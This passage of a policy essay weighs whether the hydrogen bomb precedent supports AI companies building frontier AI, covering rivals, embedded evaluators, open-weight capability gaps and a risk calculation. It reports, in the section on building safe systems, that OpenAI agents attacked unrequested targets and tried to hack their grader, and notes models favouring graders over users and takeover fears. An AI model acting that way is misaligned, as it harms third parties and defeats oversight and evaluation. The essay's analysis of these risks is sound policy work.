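American rivals remained part of the argument alongside China. Altman was still worried about Anthropic in October 2026, and Anthropic's scaling policy refers to competitors of any nationality. Competition from other American companies is a reason for one company not to stop alone, but a law or an agreement among a handful of firms could remove that reason. It would take an agreement between governments to remove China as a reason for the United States not to stop alone.

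In September 2026, after talks between the United States and China, OpenAI proposed international standards for frontier AI (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). The proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, has a section headed "The United States should lead".

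## Does the hydrogen bomb case support building frontier AI oneself?

The hydrogen bomb case supports only part of the argument for building frontier AI oneself. The Soviet record supports AI developers' forecast that rivals will keep building if one of them stops, and the developers have much better evidence for it than Truman's advisers had. But the record gives little support to the conclusion that a careful company should build frontier AI itself. In 1949 people feared what an enemy would do with a working bomb, while AI developers also fear losing control of their own systems, and being first may not reduce that danger.

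### How the two situations differ

AI developers have many rivals, whereas Truman had only one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018), in *The Algorithms of August*, predicted broad competition over AI because it is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. One company's refusal to build it therefore achieves less than an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb might have. But most of the leading companies are American, so a single US law could restrain most of them, whereas no US law could have restrained Stalin. Without government help, companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

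The General Advisory Committee knew of no civilian use for the Super, so the public would have lost nothing useful if both countries had held back. AI is a commercial product with real benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a financial interest in AI, but forgoing even a fraction of that benefit would be a serious loss.

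Money also affects what rivals do. Beria wanted a hydrogen bomb because America was going to have one, but an AI company would want to sell models even without fearing a competitor. A company that stops also leaves its customers to its competitors, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The Soviet Union would have gained nothing comparable if the United States had not pursued the Super. AI developers therefore have a better reason than Truman did to think that dropping out would strengthen their rivals.

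Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work without inspectors because America could probably detect a Soviet test from far away. A training run leaves no fallout to detect, and satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its computers are doing. A company can also use a model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with "employee-like access", and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators need the company's permission unless a law requires it to give them access, whereas American planes collected Soviet fallout without needing Moscow's permission.

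An elected president decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but private companies decide whether to build frontier AI. Teller said scientists should leave such choices to the people and their representatives, a principle that is hard to reconcile with companies making the choice themselves. Governments have not taken over the decision. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

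The most important difference between the two cases is the kind of danger. The hydrogen bomb was dangerous because people might use it, and its supporters hoped that owning one would deter the Soviets. Some fears about AI are similar, such as terrorists using it to make biological weapons or authoritarian governments using it to gain power. A careful developer with a better model might help defend against those. But people also fear that an AI could pursue aims of its own, which nobody in 1949 worried a bomb would do. One company's well-trained model does not deter another company's badly trained one, or protect the first company from its own mistakes.

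Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that this makes the comparison with an arms race misleading. One side can in theory win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but the AI itself may be the winner of an AI race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, it hardly matters whether someone else will build it anyway, because building it first only brings the disaster forward. Amodei disagrees and thinks the risks can be very small if developers make the right choices.

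### The case for being at the frontier

Amodei (2026) makes the best recent case for the developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger of building AI depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, a careful company can make its own models safer, and Amodei thinks it can make other companies' models safer too.

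Part of the case for building frontier AI oneself is that safety research needs very capable models. Amodei thinks pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then could not deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought the latest models had become extremely useful for this research, and that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

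He is probably right that researchers need to study capable models. The General Advisory Committee had a similar difficulty, since only a full test could show whether a Super worked. But researchers can study a frontier model without building its successor. Apollo Research, an outside group, has worked with OpenAI to test training meant to prevent scheming, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The group has also shown that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader wants over what users ask for. A company can refuse to let outsiders in, and outsiders cannot decide how it trains its models. These limits are a good reason to want careful people inside the leading companies, but a weaker reason to start another one.

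### Did Anthropic's example change OpenAI?

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices, and calls this a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and outsiders can rarely see the process, but the recent promises about outside evaluators allow a partial check.

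In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). On 12 September OpenAI's Altman replied in a post that this was "a great idea" and that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This is direct evidence that Anthropic's promise led to OpenAI's. But Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI development for weeks, so he may already have been inclined to make such a promise.

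It is less clear that Anthropic caused what OpenAI did next. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first assessors.

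Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented this programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of what Altman had offered, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo Research, for example, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access only to agreed parts of OpenAI's work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions.

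OpenAI had another reason to let outsiders in. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. But Altman promised the same unusual kind of access as Anthropic almost at once, so Anthropic probably led OpenAI to act sooner and influenced what it offered. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have settled for ordinary audits under the accord, though what it has delivered so far is not much stronger than that.

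Anthropic's evaluators also work under limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on much of what it could not discuss.

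A company gives up far less by letting evaluators in than by delaying a model while competitors carry on. OpenAI's response is therefore good evidence that a careful company can get rivals to adopt a practice that requires a fairly small sacrifice, but weak evidence that they would follow a company that slowed down on its own.

### Who would take over if a careful company stopped?

Developers also say that if careful companies stopped, careless ones would take their place. The best public evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison of general ability.

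Others have measured the gap in cybersecurity, where a capable model could do a lot of damage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
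|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

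AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the followers have been catching up on its tests. The real gap may be larger than any of these figures because, as Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

This is far better evidence than McMahon or Strauss had. They inferred a Soviet programme from what Soviet scientists could do, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. If Anthropic had stopped work in the autumn of 2026, another developer would very probably have matched its public models within months, and OpenAI or Google might have done so before any open-weight developer.

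The figures cannot show how fast the followers would move without a leader. Followers know that a level of ability is possible once somebody has reached it, and they can study the leader's products. Soviet designers probably gained something similar from the American Bravo test in 1954. Anthropic seems to think that its work can help rivals, since it told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The claim that rivals will build frontier AI anyway is therefore strong if it means that they will do so eventually, but weaker if it means that they will do so just as quickly whatever Anthropic does.

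Some of the developers who would take over do seem less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Developers also cannot enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it.

This supports the developers' view that it matters who is ahead, but it also limits how long a careful leader can protect anyone. Suppose Claude refuses to help with a cyberattack. On the figures above, the attacker may need to wait only four to seven months for a downloadable model that is as capable and does not refuse. A careful company can use those months to help people repair their software, but to keep its lead it has to build a better model, which gives the followers something new to match. *Artificial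 Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) discusses two ways commercial development might affect the advantage of being first in military AI. It might spread the technology quickly and so reduce that advantage, or commercial AI might be hard to adapt for military use, which would leave the leading powers with a larger one.

### What careful companies add to the race

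Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objected to the developers' plan by arguing that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should obviously consider trying to prevent anyone from building it, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it would be, as well as trying to build a safer one first. Some opponents of slowing down reply that computing power would keep growing in the meantime, so progress could jump when work resumed. That is a reason to design a slowdown carefully and to limit the growth of computing power too, but it does not show that companies should go as fast as they can.

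A new company adds money, talented people and competition to the field, even if its founders joined because they were worried. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Outsiders can check some of these decisions, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but they cannot easily compare their total effect with how much the company has sped up the field.

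Raschka's figures suggest that this contribution is substantial. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo had matched the scores of two other Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. So Anthropic, which says it entered the race to make it safer, was setting the pace among public models. OpenAI or Google might have reached the same scores only weeks later, so Anthropic may have had little effect on the date. But they were competing with Anthropic and would probably have felt less pressure without it.

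OpenAI's history also shows how people worried about AI can add to the race to build it. The company was founded to provide an alternative to Google, and people who had helped to start or lead it later founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The founders did not all have the same motives, and some would have worked on AI anyway, but the field ended up with several well-funded competitors.

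Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both a real race and the mere belief in one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They wanted researchers to find ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its promise to pause partly fits this warning, because the company cited what competitors might do. But Anthropic also gave technical reasons, and it still showed an interest in restraint seven months later, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

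Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, warned that in both the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, well-meaning people mistakenly believed they were racing a dangerous regime and helped speed up dangerous weapons programmes as a result. The warning applies only partly to AI, because the companies are plainly competing and sell their models publicly. It is more useful for judging claims that a government is secretly making an all-out effort to build superintelligence. China's open-weight models show that Chinese developers are capable, but not that Beijing has ordered such an effort.

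### Can a careful company build a safe system?

The developers' case depends on careful companies producing safer systems, and the Hugging Face attack shows how hard that may be. As Amodei describes it, OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

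Anthropic's good intentions had therefore not been enough to prevent such incidents. Its incidents were milder than OpenAI's, but those at other companies were too, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic's care was the reason.

Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own incident. He thought a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. A careful company may be better at finding and admitting such problems, but honest reporting after a failure protects people only if the failure is small enough to survive.

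Simple arithmetic helps show what Amodei and his critics disagree about. Suppose a careful company's entry raises by *w* the chance that a careful developer, rather than a careless one, is first to build a very dangerous system. Let *c* be the chance of disaster if a careless developer is first, and *k* the chance if a careful one is. Entry reduces the risk by *w* × (*c* − *k*), but it may also add risk, *d*, by speeding up the race for everyone. On these grounds, the company should enter only if *w* × (*c* − *k*) is greater than *d*.

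If, for example, *w* is 0.3, *c* is 20 per cent and *k* is 10 per cent, entry reduces the risk by 3 percentage points. If entry also made the race faster and that added 4 points, the world would be less safe, even though the company's own risk was half its rivals'. Amodei could answer that Anthropic's example improves other companies' practices, which would reduce *d* and might make it negative. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, *c* and *k* are both close to 100 per cent, so entry achieves almost nothing. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. The incidents at Anthropic suggest that care alone does not bring *k* down to zero, but they do not show how much worse a careless company would be.

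### What 1949 can and cannot tell AI developers

The history of the hydrogen bomb helps in judging the parts of the argument about how rivals behave, but it provides little evidence on whether AI developers can control their systems.

| What an AI developer might assume | Evidence from the hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|
| Rivals will build it if we stop | Some support: the Soviets would probably have built the bomb, but later |
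| Our work does not speed them up | Evidence against: Stalin's order followed Truman's announcement |
| We can tell what rivals intend from what they are able to do | Evidence against: both sides misread each other this way |
| Rivals would never agree to stop | None, because nobody made an offer |
| A single person's refusal makes no difference | True of most jobs, but not clearly of the people with the key ideas or the most influence |
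| A careful developer can keep control of what it builds | None |
| It is safer for a careful developer to be ahead | Very little, because the danger was of a different kind |

The fact that neither country has used its hydrogen bombs in war offers only limited reassurance about AI. If deterrence was part of the reason, it worked because each government controlled its own weapons and feared the other's. An AI system that its developers could not control might not respond to threats as a government does. The hydrogen bomb's history is therefore more relevant to states that might misuse AI than to companies that might lose control of it.

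Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible". He may be right, since a pause would have to include Chinese developers and would be much harder to check than a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. But the events of 1950 don't support his claim, because the United States never asked the Soviet Union to agree to such a ban. The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
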